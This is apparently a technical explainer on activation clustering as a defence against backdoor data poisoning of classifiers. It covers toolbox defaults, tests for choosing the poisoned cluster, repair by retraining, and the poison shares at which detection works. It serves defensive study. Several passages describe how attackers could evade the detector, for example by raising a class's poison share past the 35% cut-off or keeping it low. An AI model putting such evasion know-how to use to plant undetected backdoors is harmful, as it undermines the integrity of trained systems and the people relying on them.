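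The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's current documentation for *art.defences.detector.poison* describes the available options but does not give defaults for the clustering settings. An early guide to the library, *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018), lists several defaults that differ from the settings used in the original experiments.

| Setting | Current choices | Original experiments | Default in the early guide |
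|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | PCA, FastICA or t-SNE | ICA | PCA |
| Number of dimensions | Chosen by the user | 10 | None given; 10 in the sample code |
| Clustering method | k-means only | k-means | k-means |
| Number of clusters | 1 or more | 2 | 2 |
| How to pick the poisoned cluster | Smaller size, or distance between clusters | Retraining without the suspect cluster | Smaller size |

FastICA is a widely used algorithm for ICA, and t-SNE is mainly used to plot high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. The library can also run the retraining test from the original experiments, but only if the user sets a threshold for it.

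A user who accepts the early defaults therefore runs a different procedure from the one that produced the near-perfect scores. The software uses PCA instead of ICA and flags the smaller cluster without checking whether the class is poisoned. Since k-means divides clean classes too, this rule flags clean examples in every unpoisoned class. In the ten-value example without the 6s, it would flag the two 1s. The user can reproduce the original method more closely by selecting FastICA, ten dimensions and two clusters, and setting a threshold for the retraining test.

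The same caution applies to published comparisons. BackdoorBench's version of activation clustering also compresses the activations with PCA and uses two clusters by default, so a poor result could come from the change of compression method as well as from a weakness in the original idea.

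## How does the defender decide which cluster is poisoned and repair the model?

K-means splits clean classes too, so before deleting anything, the defender has to distinguish a cluster of doctored stop signs from, for example, a cluster of badly lit speed-limit signs. Chen and colleagues proposed three automatic tests and tried each on poisoned and clean versions of ten classes. They also suggested ways to summarise a cluster so that a person can check it.

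### Retraining without the suspect cluster

In exclusionary reclassification, the defender removes one cluster from the training set, trains a new network on everything else and uses it to classify the removed examples. If the cluster contains doctored stop signs labelled "speed limit", the new network has not learned to link the trigger to that label, so it should classify most of them as stop signs. If the cluster contains real speed-limit signs, the new network can still learn what they look like from the other cluster, and should recognise most of the removed ones. The score is a ratio:

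reclassification score = l / p

In this score, l is the number of removed examples whose existing label the new network predicts, and p is the number it assigns to the most common other class. Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1, so a cluster counts as clean if it scores above 1 and poisoned if it scores below 1. For a poisoned cluster, the most common other class is the suspected source class. For example, if the new network classifies 100 removed "speed-limit" images as 2 speed-limit signs, 95 stop signs and 3 warning signs, the score is 2/95, or about 0.02.

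This test relies on the removed cluster containing nearly all the poisoned images. If many remain in the other cluster, the new network also learns the backdoor. It then gives the removed images the target label, so l rises and the poisoned cluster passes as clean.

Clean-label poison also passes the test, because its labels are correct and a network without the backdoor should agree with them. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022), which attacks malware detectors with correctly labelled examples, omits it because the test was designed for examples whose labels had been changed.

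### Comparing the sizes of the clusters

A much cheaper test needs no retraining. Chen and colleagues found that k-means put more than 99% of the poisoned examples in a different cluster from the clean ones, while clean classes tended to split more evenly. The defender therefore picks a limit t, the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly have poisoned, and flags a cluster if:

examples in the cluster / examples in the class ≤ t

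The defender has to guess t, and an attacker who poisons a larger share of the class escapes the test.

### Measuring how distinct the clusters are

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each example, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Its silhouette is:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

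The value is close to 1 if the example is much nearer to its own cluster than to the other, about 0 if it lies between the two, and negative if it is nearer to the other cluster. The score for the class is the average over all its examples. If this score is high, the defender treats the smaller cluster as poisoned, assuming that the attacker has poisoned at most half of the class.

In the ten-value example from the k-means run, the eight clean values and the two 6s give:

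| Value | How many | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1.14 | 7 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.57 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.14 | 5 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 |

The average silhouette score is about 0.88. Real scores were far lower, partly because real activations also vary in directions unrelated to the poison. In the earlier ten-coordinate calculation, typical distances were about 4.5 within a group and 6.7 between groups, which gives a silhouette of only about 0.33. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15.

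A high score alone does not indicate poison either. Without the two 6s, k-means splits the eight clean values into groups of six and two, with a silhouette score of 0.70. A threshold of 0.15 would flag the class with or without the 6s, so a score means little unless the defender knows what clean data of the same kind would produce.

### The three tests on ten classes

Chen and colleagues poisoned 15% of each class, except for the warning signs (30%) and the negative film reviews (about 9%).

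| Class | Reclassification score: poisoned / clean | Smaller cluster: poisoned / clean | Silhouette: poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 0.01 / 15.18 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 1 | 0 / 8.92 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| Digit 2 | 0.01 / 8.35 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 |
| Digit 3 | 0.01 / 6.49 | 15% / 44% | 0.21 / 0.08 |
| Digit 4 | 0 / 15.47 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 |
| Digit 5 | 0 / 9.4 | 15% / 37% | 0.16 / 0.08 |
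| Merged 7, 8 and 9 | 0.01 / 23.74 | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 |
| Speed-limit signs | 0.13 / 3.54 | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| Warning signs | 0 / 5.83 | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| Negative reviews | 0.01 / 315.5 | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 |

Reclassification gave the correct result every time. Poisoned clusters scored between 0 and 0.13 and clean ones at least 3.54, so the exact threshold hardly matters. Several scores do not match the percentages that Chen and colleagues report with them. For the poisoned reviews, the new network gave 5% their own label and 95% the other one, which makes the score 0.05, not the reported 0.01. These discrepancies do not change which clusters are judged poisoned. In every clean class, more than half of the removed examples received their own label, so the score must exceed 1, and in every poisoned class at most 5% did.

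The percentages also show two weaknesses in the test. The new network recognised only 57% of the removed clean 5s, probably because k-means had grouped 5s written in a similar way and left few like them to learn from. A more unusual subgroup could score below 1 even if it contained no poison. The new network also classified only 45% of the poisoned speed-limit signs as stop signs. It classified none as speed-limit signs, so the test still detected the poison, but it identified the source class much less clearly.

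The size test would classify all twenty cases correctly only with a limit between 29% and 30%, because the poisoned warning signs split 29/71 and two of the clean classes split 30/70. According to *Jigsaw Puzzle*, the code that Chen and colleagues released treats any cluster smaller than 35% of its class as poisoned. On these data that rule would catch all ten poisoned classes, but it would also wrongly flag 30% of the clean 4s and 30% of the clean merged class.

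Silhouette scores did worse. Chen and colleagues write that every poisoned class scored higher than its clean version, but their table shows 0.09 for the warning signs with and without poison, even though k-means had separated the poisoned signs from the clean ones perfectly. The best possible threshold, about 0.12, would catch eight of the ten poisoned classes without a false alarm. A threshold of 0.10 would flag three clean classes.

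Combining the size and silhouette tests can still give wrong results. The default rule in TrojanVision's *training_filtering*, another Python implementation of activation clustering, flags a cluster if it holds less than 35% of the class and the silhouette score exceeds 0.1. Applied to the table above, the rule would miss the poisoned warning signs and wrongly flag the clean merged class. It might or might not flag the poisoned 2s, because their score of 0.10 is rounded.

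Chen and colleagues also tried the gap statistic, which compares how well one cluster and two clusters fit the data. They found it largely unsuccessful and concluded that reclassification was the best of the automatic tests.

### Silhouette thresholds on other networks

A threshold chosen on these small networks does not work on larger ones. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, trained four types of network on clean CIFAR-10 images. The highest silhouette scores of any class in the four types were 0.52, 0.29, 0.23 and 0.24, so a threshold of 0.15 would have raised a false alarm on all of them.

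Even for one type of network, the score varied between training runs. Six clean networks of a wide design had maximum silhouettes from 0.35 to 0.51. Xiang and colleagues set the threshold for this design at 0.52 to avoid false alarms, and the test then missed more than half of 18 attacks. For several of those attacks, k-means had separated the poison well. With the chessboard trigger and three source classes, for instance, one cluster held 98.3% of the poisoned images and no clean ones. (They compressed the activations with PCA instead of ICA, which may have changed the scores.)

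*PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) reports a silhouette score of 0.62 for two clusters in a poisoned network-traffic classifier. It counts this as a failure of activation clustering because three clusters scored higher, at 0.73. But 0.62 is far above the original rule's threshold, so the class would look poisoned under that rule. Neither interpretation is reliable without scores from a clean version of the classifier.

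A defender with a clean reference set could measure the normal silhouette score of each class and flag any class whose score is unusually high, as Chen and colleagues recommend where possible. But this gives up the method's main advantage, which is that it needs no trusted data.

### What retraining costs

Reclassification is the most accurate test in the original experiments, but it takes by far the most computation. Xiang and colleagues point out that testing both clusters of every class requires training two new networks per class. Training one CIFAR-10 network took them 3,060 seconds, so training all twenty would take about 17 hours on the same machine. A dataset with a thousand classes would need 2,000 training runs.

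The defender can reduce computation by running a quick test first and retraining only for the clusters it flags. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox works this way if the user turns on its retraining test. If the first test misses a poisoned cluster, the retraining test is never run on it.

If the test confirms that a cluster is poisoned and no other class contains poison, the retrained network is already the repaired model, because it learned from all the data except that cluster. The low score also shows that the trigger no longer sends most of the removed images to the target class.

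### Looking at the clusters

A person can often identify the poisoned cluster in seconds by looking at its images. Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking all the images in a cluster and arranging them in a mosaic. The mosaic for the poisoned speed-limit cluster showed stop signs with an imitation Post-it note on each. Nicolae and colleagues show two similar mosaics for images labelled 5, one containing 5s and the other containing 4s with a small dot in the bottom right corner.

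The defender can also average the images in each cluster, pixel by pixel. For the class labelled 0, one average looked like a 0 and the other like a 9, the source class of the poisoned images. Averaging works for digits and cropped signs because the objects fill the frame in roughly the same position. Averages of ordinary photographs would probably be too blurred to help.

Text needs a different kind of summary. Chen and colleagues reduced words to their stems, so that "story" and "stories" both became "stori", and removed very common words, including those common across all the reviews. They then applied latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that finds topics, or groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The larger cluster of "negative" reviews had topics containing words such as "bad", "dull" and "never". In the smaller cluster, the top word in both topics was "travelerthehors",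 the stem of the trigger. Its topics also included "good", "fun" and "funni", which are unexpected in negative reviews. One review in that cluster began "Best indie of the year, so far", which confirmed that the attacker had changed its label.

In all these examples the content plainly contradicts the label. Inspection would be much less useful against clean-label poison with a faint trigger, since every image in the mosaic would show an object that matches its label. Inspection also takes time, because a thousand classes produce 2,000 mosaics.

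### Removing or relabelling the poison

Once the defender has identified the poisoned cluster, the simplest repair is to delete it and train a new network from scratch. Chen and colleagues propose a faster method, relabelling the poisoned examples with their source class and continuing to train the existing network on them. Stop signs with a yellow square are then labelled correctly as stop signs, and the network learns that the square does not change the sign's class.

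In a test on a digit classifier with 33% of its data poisoned, continuing to train the model on only the relabelled examples converged after 14 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 80 epochs for training from scratch on the full dataset. Because the relabelled examples were about a third of the data, the repair took about one-seventeenth of the computation.

Before the repair, the error on a mixture of clean and triggered test digits was between 31.3% and 35.2%, depending on the class. This is about what we would expect if a third of the test digits carried the trigger and the network misclassified nearly all of those. After the repair, the error was at most 1.6%, and zero for two of the ten classes.

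Relabelling requires knowing the source class. If a cluster contains poison from several classes, such as the stop signs and speed-limit signs planted among the warning signs, a single new label would be wrong for some of it. Clean-label poison already has the right label, so relabelling cannot fix it.

One of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's functions for this repair trains the model on 70% of the relabelled examples by default and uses the other 30% to check whether the trigger still works. Training stops when the backdoor succeeds at most 1% of the time or after 50 epochs. The check covers only triggers that appear in the flagged examples, so it cannot reveal a second backdoor that the clustering missed.

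### When some of the poison remains

Retraining repairs the network only if the defender has removed enough of the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) poisoned 1% of the training images with the *BadNets* patch, then removed varying shares of the poisoned images before retraining. Removing less than 80% of them did not improve accuracy on triggered images. On CIFAR-10, where 500 images were poisoned, leaving about 100 of them in the training set was therefore enough to sustain the backdoor.

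How much is enough depends on the trigger. Xiang and colleagues used activation clustering to clean poisoned CIFAR-10 sets, telling it which class was the target, and then retrained:

| Trigger | Source classes | Poison removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local pattern C | 1 | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Local pattern C | 9 | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Local pattern D | 9 | 89.1% | 1.4% |

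Both patterns change only a few pixels. With nine source classes, about 40 images carrying pattern C were left and the attack still worked more than half the time, while about 59 images carrying pattern D had almost no effect. Detection with a true positive rate of around 90% can therefore either repair the model or leave the backdoor largely intact.

Goel and colleagues also tested selective synaptic dampening, which works better when some poisoned images have been missed. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the flagged examples than for the rest of the data. It removed the effect of the patch when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Every flagged image in these experiments was poisoned, whereas a defender using activation clustering may also flag clean images.

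### What the discarded clean data costs

Removing clean examples by mistake leaves the network with less to learn from, and the effect depends on how many are removed and which ones. In one of Xiang and colleagues' experiments, activation clustering removed 45% of the clean images in the target class, about 2,250 of the 50,000 training images. Overall accuracy was 90.8% before retraining and 90.3% after. Because overall accuracy averages ten classes, that half-point drop could come from a five-point drop in the target class alone.

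The losses can be much larger if the defender doesn't test whether a class is poisoned. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-Influence*, ran activation clustering on CIFAR-10 sets containing 500 poisoned images. It found 93% to 99% of them, but only about 2% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it flagged roughly 22,000 of the 50,000 images. That is about as many as a defender would discard by deleting the smaller cluster of every class. Retraining without the flagged images brought attack success below 5% for only three of the six attacks tested across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

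Li and colleagues' results for two other detectors suggest how discarding clean images along with the poison affects accuracy. On Imagenette, a ten-class selection of ImageNet photographs, with 10% of the training images poisoned, both detectors found at least 99% of the poison, and retraining removed the backdoor. One detector also discarded clean images amounting to about 35% of the training set, and the retrained network's accuracy was 68.7%. The other discarded about 10%, and accuracy was 79.7%.

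Li and colleagues found that retraining from scratch and fine-tuning on the remaining data both worked well even when some clean images had been wrongly flagged as poisoned. Selective synaptic dampening considerably reduced accuracy in that case, because it weakens whatever the flagged examples depend on, including features the network needs for clean images. It is therefore better suited to a short list of confirmed poisoned examples, and retraining is better when the list is long and includes many clean ones.

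Deleting one cluster of a clean class may also remove most of the examples of a particular kind, rather than a random sample, and the retrained network then recognises that kind less well, as happened with the clean 5s. In Chen and colleagues' clean speed-limit class, the retrained network recognised 75% of the removed signs.

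## How much poison must a class contain for the method to work?

Activation clustering works when poison makes up a moderate share of the target class. In the most detailed tests, on handwritten digits, it worked from a share of about 15% up to a limit somewhere between 26% and 36%, though clean-label poison had to reach a higher share before the method found it. If the class contains less poison, k-means tends to split the clean examples in half and leave the poison mixed in with them. If it contains more, k-means can still separate the poison, but the size test no longer identifies the poisoned cluster, and once poisoned examples are the majority, the smaller cluster is the clean one.

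### Why k-means misses a small poisoned group

K-means looks for the cut that reduces its sum of squares the most. Splitting n points into groups of n₁ and n₂, whose means are a distance D apart, reduces that sum by:

(n₁n₂ / n) · D²

Suppose one group is the poison and makes up a share a of the class. Then n₁ is an and n₂ is (1 − a)n, which gives:

separating the poison: n · a(1 − a) · D²

In the earlier ten-value example, two values were poisoned and the group means were 6 apart. The formula gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 36 = 57.6, which equals the sum's drop from 61.6 to 4.

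The competing cut goes through the middle of the clean examples. Suppose these form a bell-shaped cloud with standard deviation s in the direction in which they vary most. The average of the upper half of a bell curve lies √(2/π) standard deviations above the middle, or about 0.8, a result that Tarpey and Flury (1996), in *Self-Consistency*, use as an example. The means of the two halves are therefore about 1.6s apart, and the same formula gives:

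halving the clean examples: n(1 − a) · (2/π) · s²

Chakravarti, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2019), in *Gaussian Mixture Clustering Using Relative Tests of Fit*, derive the same reduction of 2/π, or about 0.64, times s² per point for k-means on a bell-shaped cloud with any number of dimensions. Cancelling n(1 − a) from both expressions leaves an approximate condition for k-means to separate the poison:

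a · D² > 0.64 · s²

For example, take a class of 1,000 examples with s = 1 and D = 5. If 100 are poisoned, separating them reduces the sum by 2,250, while splitting the clean examples in half reduces it by only 573. If 10 are poisoned, the reductions are 248 and 630, so k-means splits the clean examples instead, even though the poisoned ones are just as far away.

| Distance between the group means | Smallest class share k-means can separate | Poison rate with ten equal classes |
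|---|---|---|
| 2s | 16% | 1.9% |
| 3s | 7% | 0.8% |
| 4s | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5s | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 10s | 0.6% | 0.06% |

(The last column assumes corrupted labels and a single target class.)

This is a general weakness of k-means. *K means clustering versus validation measures* found that the algorithm tends to produce clusters of fairly similar size, whatever the true sizes of the groups in the data.

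### What the estimate leaves out

The condition compares only two possible cuts and treats the poison as one compact group. If the poisoned examples vary as much as the clean ones, halving the class also reduces their contribution to the sum, and the smallest detectable share of poison at D = 3s rises from 7% to nearly 8%. Natural subgroups among the clean examples can raise it more. If the clean examples form two compact, equal groups that are as far from each other as the poison is from the clean average, the poison must exceed about 25% of the class before separating it becomes the better cut.

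Even with equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, k-means may not separate them. Chakravarti and colleagues proved this for two bell-shaped groups of equal size, using a version of k-means with symmetrically placed centres. If the groups have a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them and their means are 3 apart, the theorem guarantees that k-means cuts between the groups if the standard deviation in the widest other direction is below about 1.8. Above about 2.6, k-means cuts across that wide direction and puts half of each group in each cluster.

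The calculation changes under the original method's ICA step, which usually scales every component to the same variance. The gap between poisoned and clean examples adds to the variance of its own component, so the scaling shrinks the gap. Halving a bell-shaped component removes about 64% of its variance, so k-means separates the poison only if the gap accounts for more than 64% of the variance in its component. With w as the standard deviation within each group along that component, the condition becomes:

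a(1 − a) · D² > 1.75 · w²

The smallest share is about 7.6% if the groups are 5w apart and 1.8% if they are 10w apart. These figures are also approximate, because real components need not follow a bell curve.

Both versions treat D as fixed, but it probably grows as the attacker adds poison. In their benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that networks usually learned poisoned examples faster at higher poison rates. They conclude that higher rates amplify the difference between poisoned and clean examples, which can make an attack easier to defend against. Very low poison rates may therefore be especially hard for k-means, because both the share and the distance are small. Wu and colleagues list defending against weak attacks at low poison rates as an open challenge.

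### Why the size test fails at high shares

When poison makes up a large share of a class, the problem is deciding which cluster to flag. Suppose k-means separates the poison perfectly and the defender flags any cluster that holds at most 35% of the class. If 20% of the class is poisoned, the defender flags the poison. At 45%, the clusters hold 45% and 55% of the class, so the defender flags neither. At 70%, the defender flags the clean examples, which make up the remaining 30%.

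A rule that always flags the smaller cluster will flag one whatever share of the class is poisoned, but once that share exceeds half, it flags the clean examples instead. A defender who deletes the flagged examples then removes the genuine members of the class and trains the next network on the poisoned ones.

To reach a 35% share of a class with 1,000 genuine examples, an attacker needs about 540 poisoned examples. That is a poison rate of 5.4% in a dataset with ten equal classes, but only 0.054% in one with a thousand. When a dataset has many classes, an attacker can therefore push one class past the cut-off while altering very little of the data.

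Chen and colleagues' retraining test doesn't depend on cluster size, so it could still flag a poisoned cluster that holds most of the class. But if the defender removes the clean cluster, the new network is trained only on poisoned images for the target label and may fail to recognise clean ones. Both clusters could then fail the test, and a person would have to look at the images to tell which cluster is which.

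### Tests from 2.5% to 55% of a class

The most detailed measurements come from Guo and colleagues, who used activation clustering as a baseline for their own detector in 2023. They poisoned MNIST with a 3 × 3 pixel patch, taking the source images from all nine non-target digits. For each share of poison in the target class, they trained ten networks, one for each target digit. They counted only attacks with a success rate above 90% and almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, so every network counted had a working backdoor.

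Guo and colleagues also ran the attack with clean labels. This was much harder, and only three to five of the ten attempts succeeded at each poison share in the table. The true positive rates depend on a size cut-off that they chose using clean images, whereas AUROC shows whether any cut-off would have worked.

| Class share | Corrupted labels: true positive rate | Corrupted labels: AUROC | Clean labels: true positive rate | Clean labels: AUROC |
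|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0 | 0.563 | – | – |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.628 | – | – |
| 6.9% | – | – | 0 | 0.533 |
| 9.6% | 0.40 | 0.757 | 0 | 0.528 |
| 13.4% | 0.79 | 0.958 | 0 | 0.610 |
| 18.6% | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.38 | 0.746 |
| 25.8% | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.93 | 0.959 |
| 35.9% | 0 | 0.998 | 0.32 | 0.975 |
| 45% | – | – | 0 | 0.969 |
| 55% | 0 | 0.001 | – | – |

In an attack with corrupted labels, poisoned images made up 2.5% of a class, or only about 154 of some 60,000 images overall. The attack still succeeded, and activation clustering found none of the poisoned images.

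The averages of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.79 probably come from an all-or-nothing pattern. They are close to what we would expect if the method had found nearly all the poison for one, four and eight of the ten target digits, respectively, and none for the others. This fits the k-means condition, under which the best cut changes abruptly once the poisoned share is large enough. If the condition holds here, the poison lay between about 1.9s and 5s from the clean examples, depending on the digit, but Guo and colleagues did not measure these distances.

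When 35.9% of the class was poisoned, the clusters still matched the poison almost perfectly (AUROC 0.998), but they were too similar in size for the cut-off to flag either. At 55%, k-means again separated the two groups, but the smaller one consisted of clean digits, so the ranking was almost exactly backwards (AUROC 0.001).

A different trigger, a gradual change in brightness across the image, gave almost the same results with corrupted labels. The true positive rate was 0.40 when 9.6% of the class was poisoned and 0.99 at 18.6%, then fell to 0 at 35.9%.

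At low shares, these results are much worse than those of Chen and colleagues, whose clusters matched the poison almost perfectly with 10% of each digit class poisoned. The size cut-off explains at most part of the difference, because an AUROC of 0.757 at 9.6% means that no cut-off would have worked well. One likely cause is that Chen and colleagues took the poison for each digit from a single source class, while Guo and colleagues mixed nine. Poison from nine digits is probably more scattered and so harder to isolate in one cluster.

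Clean-label poison had to make up roughly twice as large a share of the class as corrupted-label poison to be detected at similar rates. The k-means condition implies a difference in this direction, because clean-label poison tends to lie closer to the clean examples. In the earlier three-coordinate example, the squared distance was 64 for clean-label poison and 96 for corrupted-label poison, so by the approximate condition the clean-label share would have to be one and a half times as large.

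### Results on other images

The lower limit was similar on several other datasets. For clean-label attacks on pictures of clothing, AUROC was 0.513 when poison made up 9.6% of the class, 0.940 at 13.4%, and 1.000 from 18.6% to 45%. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, AUROC was about 0.77 at 9.6%, the smallest share tested. For an attack that worked only on images from one source class, AUROC was about 0.75 at shares up to 13.4%, but detection worked very well from 18.6% up.

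The upper limit varied more between datasets. On photographs of faces, the method failed at 55% poison, as it had on MNIST. On 16 classes of German traffic signs with a wave pattern as the trigger, AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.917 at 45% to 0.869 at 55%. Guo and colleagues give no reason for the difference. K-means may have split the poisoned images, which came from many kinds of sign, between the two clusters, so that the smaller cluster still consisted mainly of poisoned images.

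Wu and colleagues measured attack success after applying activation clustering to CIFAR-10 at poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. With corrupted labels and a single target class, poison makes up about 1% to 50% of that class at these rates. In most cases, they found that attack success rose with the poison rate, as it did without a defence. It should have dipped in the middle of the range if the method repaired models there. The method may still have found poison, because a backdoor can survive after a defender removes most of the poisoned examples.

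### Why no single cut-off worked

Guo and colleagues chose the size cut-off that brought the average false positive rate on clean validation images as close as possible to 5%. The same procedure worked for several other detectors they tested, but they found no cut-off that worked for activation clustering at every class share.

False positives come in large blocks because when the size test wrongly flags a clean class, it flags the whole smaller cluster. With ten equal classes, flagging 40% of one class adds four percentage points to the overall false positive rate, so a 5% target allows about one such false alarm. On the training data, the chosen cut-off often produced false positive rates well below 5%, sometimes zero, and also missed the poison.

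The more basic difficulty is that clean and poisoned classes can split in the same proportions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the smaller cluster of a clean class held between 30% and 47% of its examples. A class that is 36% poison can also split 36/64, so a defender cannot identify the poisoned class from cluster sizes alone. Raising the cut-off to catch that poison would also flag some clean classes, and lowering it would give an attacker a wider range of poison shares to use.

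### Chest X-rays and CIFAR-10

The same cut-off can succeed on one dataset and fail on another, as *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) shows. Tamang added a small white square to images in CIFAR-10 and in a set of 4,708 chest X-rays labelled normal or pneumonia. The software compressed the activations to ten dimensions with PCA, split them into two clusters with k-means and flagged the smaller one if it held at most 35% of the class. Tamang trained five networks at each poison rate.

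| Dataset | Poison rate | Class share | Attack success rate | Share of poison flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 3.7% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 100% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0% |

At the same poison rate of 10%, poison made up a much larger share of the target class in CIFAR-10 than in the X-rays, because each CIFAR-10 class held only 10% of the images before poisoning. The X-ray target class held 25.8%, so its share of poison stayed well below the cut-off.

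The X-ray result at 3.7% shows that the lower limit of the band can be far below the roughly 15% needed for the digits. By the approximate condition, the poison must have been more than about 4s from the clean X-rays. The network also matters. In two attacks on CIFAR-10 that both used a 3 × 3 patch, the method found 91.6% of the poison with Tamang's small network at a share of 9%, but its AUROC was only about 0.77 with Guo and colleagues' deeper network at nearly the same share.

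The method failed on CIFAR-10, flagging none of the 50,000 training images in any of the five runs, although half of the 10,000 images in the target class were poisoned. Tamang confirmed the class composition and the number of flags directly. When poisoned images made up 28% of the X-ray class, the method flagged between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images and no clean ones.

Tamang inferred the cause of the failure without examining the clusters. K-means may have separated the poison, but with about half the class in each cluster, neither would have been small enough for the 35% cut-off to flag. Or it may have split the class fairly evenly in some other way, leaving poison in both clusters. The first explanation is plausible because k-means isolated nearly all the poison in the same dataset when the poison share was 33%. Guo and colleagues' digits also remained separate at shares where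 the size test failed. But spectral scoring, which doesn't use a size cut-off, did little better than chance on the same CIFAR-10 data, so the cut-off may not have been the only problem.

If the clusters did follow the poison, the attacker could have escaped detection by adding about 200 poisoned images to the 2,500 already in the class, which would have raised their share from 33% to more than 35%.

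### False alarms on unpoisoned data

Tamang also ran the method on clean versions of both datasets. It flagged no X-rays in any of the five runs. On CIFAR-10 it flagged nothing in three runs, but 1,731 and 1,499 images (3.46% and 3.00% of the training set) in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices made in training.

Tamang could not explain why only two runs produced false alarms, but suggested that some networks may group clean images by visual subclass or put near-duplicates together. Each alarm could have come from an ordinary uneven split of a single clean class. A CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so 1,731 is 34.6% of one class, just under the cut-off, and 1,499 is 30.0%.

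If so, a 29% cut-off would have prevented both false alarms. But it would also have missed the CIFAR-10 attack in which poisoned samples made up 33% of the class. The 35% cut-off caught 96% of those samples.

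## When do poisoned and clean examples fail to separate?

Activation clustering can miss poisoned examples that form a distinct group if the group is too small for k-means to isolate or the defender flags the wrong cluster. It can also miss poisoned examples that lie among the clean ones in activation space, where no grouping method could find them. The detection score can be zero in any of these cases, so a low score alone does not show that the poisoned and clean examples failed to separate.

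The method relies on four assumptions:

| Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| The first network learned the backdoor | Too little poison, too little training, or relabelling that is hard to learn |
| Poisoned examples in a class share an activation pattern that clean ones lack | A weak trigger, or poison designed to resemble clean examples in activation space |
| The clean examples in a class are roughly uniform | Natural subgroups, or a second kind of object under the same label |
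| The layer examined shows the difference | An attack whose effect appears mainly in other layers |

### Networks that have not learned the backdoor

Poison that one network has not learned can still plant a backdoor in another network trained on the same data. The risk is greatest early in training. Hou and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, in which each poisoned image gets a random label, on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. Some of these attacks had a success rate close to zero during the first ten passes through the data. By the end of training, the network misclassified 92.5% of images carrying the *BadNets* patch. A defender who stopped training early to save time could therefore examine a network that had not yet learned the backdoor.

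An attack can have a high success rate even when the network learned little from the poison. The Blend trigger overlays a faint picture on the whole image. Even a network trained on clean data misclassified 69.6% of images with this trigger, compared with 80.8% for the network trained on untargeted poison. Much of the apparent success came from the picture obscuring the image. This effect does not come from the training data, so clustering that data cannot detect it.

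### Scores by type of attack

Qi and colleagues tested activation clustering against many attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. They trained ResNet-18 three times for each attack and flagged any cluster that held less than 35% of its class. The poison rate differs between attacks because they tried to use the lowest rate at which each attack still worked well.

| Attack | Type | CIFAR-10: poison rate (class share) | CIFAR-10: poison found | GTSRB: poison rate | GTSRB: poison found |
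|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 0.3% (3%) | 100% | 1% | 97.0% |
| Blend | Faint overlay | 0.3% (3%) | 65.6% | 1% | 95.6% |
| Trojan | Fixed trigger | 0.3% (3%) | 0% | 1% | 98.7% |
| Label-consistent | Clean-label | 0.3% (3%) | 0% | – | – |
| SIG | Clean-label | 2% (20%) | 99.5% | 2% | 80.2% |
| Dynamic | Trigger varies by image | 0.3% (3%) | 0% | 0.3% | 86.6% |
| ISSBA | Trigger varies by image | 2% (17%) | 93.1% | – | – |
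| WaNet | Trigger varies by image | 5% (33%) | 94.8% | 5% | 0% |
| TaCT | Works for one source class | 0.3% (3%) | 0% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

(The class shares follow from the poison rates and CIFAR-10's ten equal classes.)

On CIFAR-10, the poison's share of its class explains these scores better than the type of attack does. Activation clustering found nearly all the clean-label poison when it made up 20% of the class, and none when it made up 3%. Among three attacks whose triggers vary by image, the method found more than 90% of the poison in two, at shares of 17% and 33%, and none in the third, at 3%. When Hou and colleagues tested that third attack, as IAD, with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the method found 99.5% of the poison. Triggers that look different in every image can therefore still produce activations similar enough to cluster.

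At a poisoned share of 3%, only the BadNets patch was detected every time. The approximate k-means condition implies that images with this patch were more than about 4.7 standard deviations from the clean ones. Blend seems to have been detected either almost fully or not at all in each run, since its mean of 65.6% and standard deviation of 46.4 are what two runs at about 98% and one at zero would produce.

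Another detector's results suggest that k-means, not a lack of separation, caused several of the zeros. SPECTRE, which also uses hidden-layer activations, found all the poisoned images in the label-consistent, Dynamic and TaCT attacks on CIFAR-10. Qi and colleagues gave it the amount of poison in advance, and it removed only about 225 images from each of five classes. These included all 150 poisoned images, which must therefore have stood out from the clean ones.

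The zero for Trojan is doubtful, because that attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.7% after activation clustering and retraining. This should not happen if all the poison was still in the training set, so either the zero or the reported fall is probably wrong.

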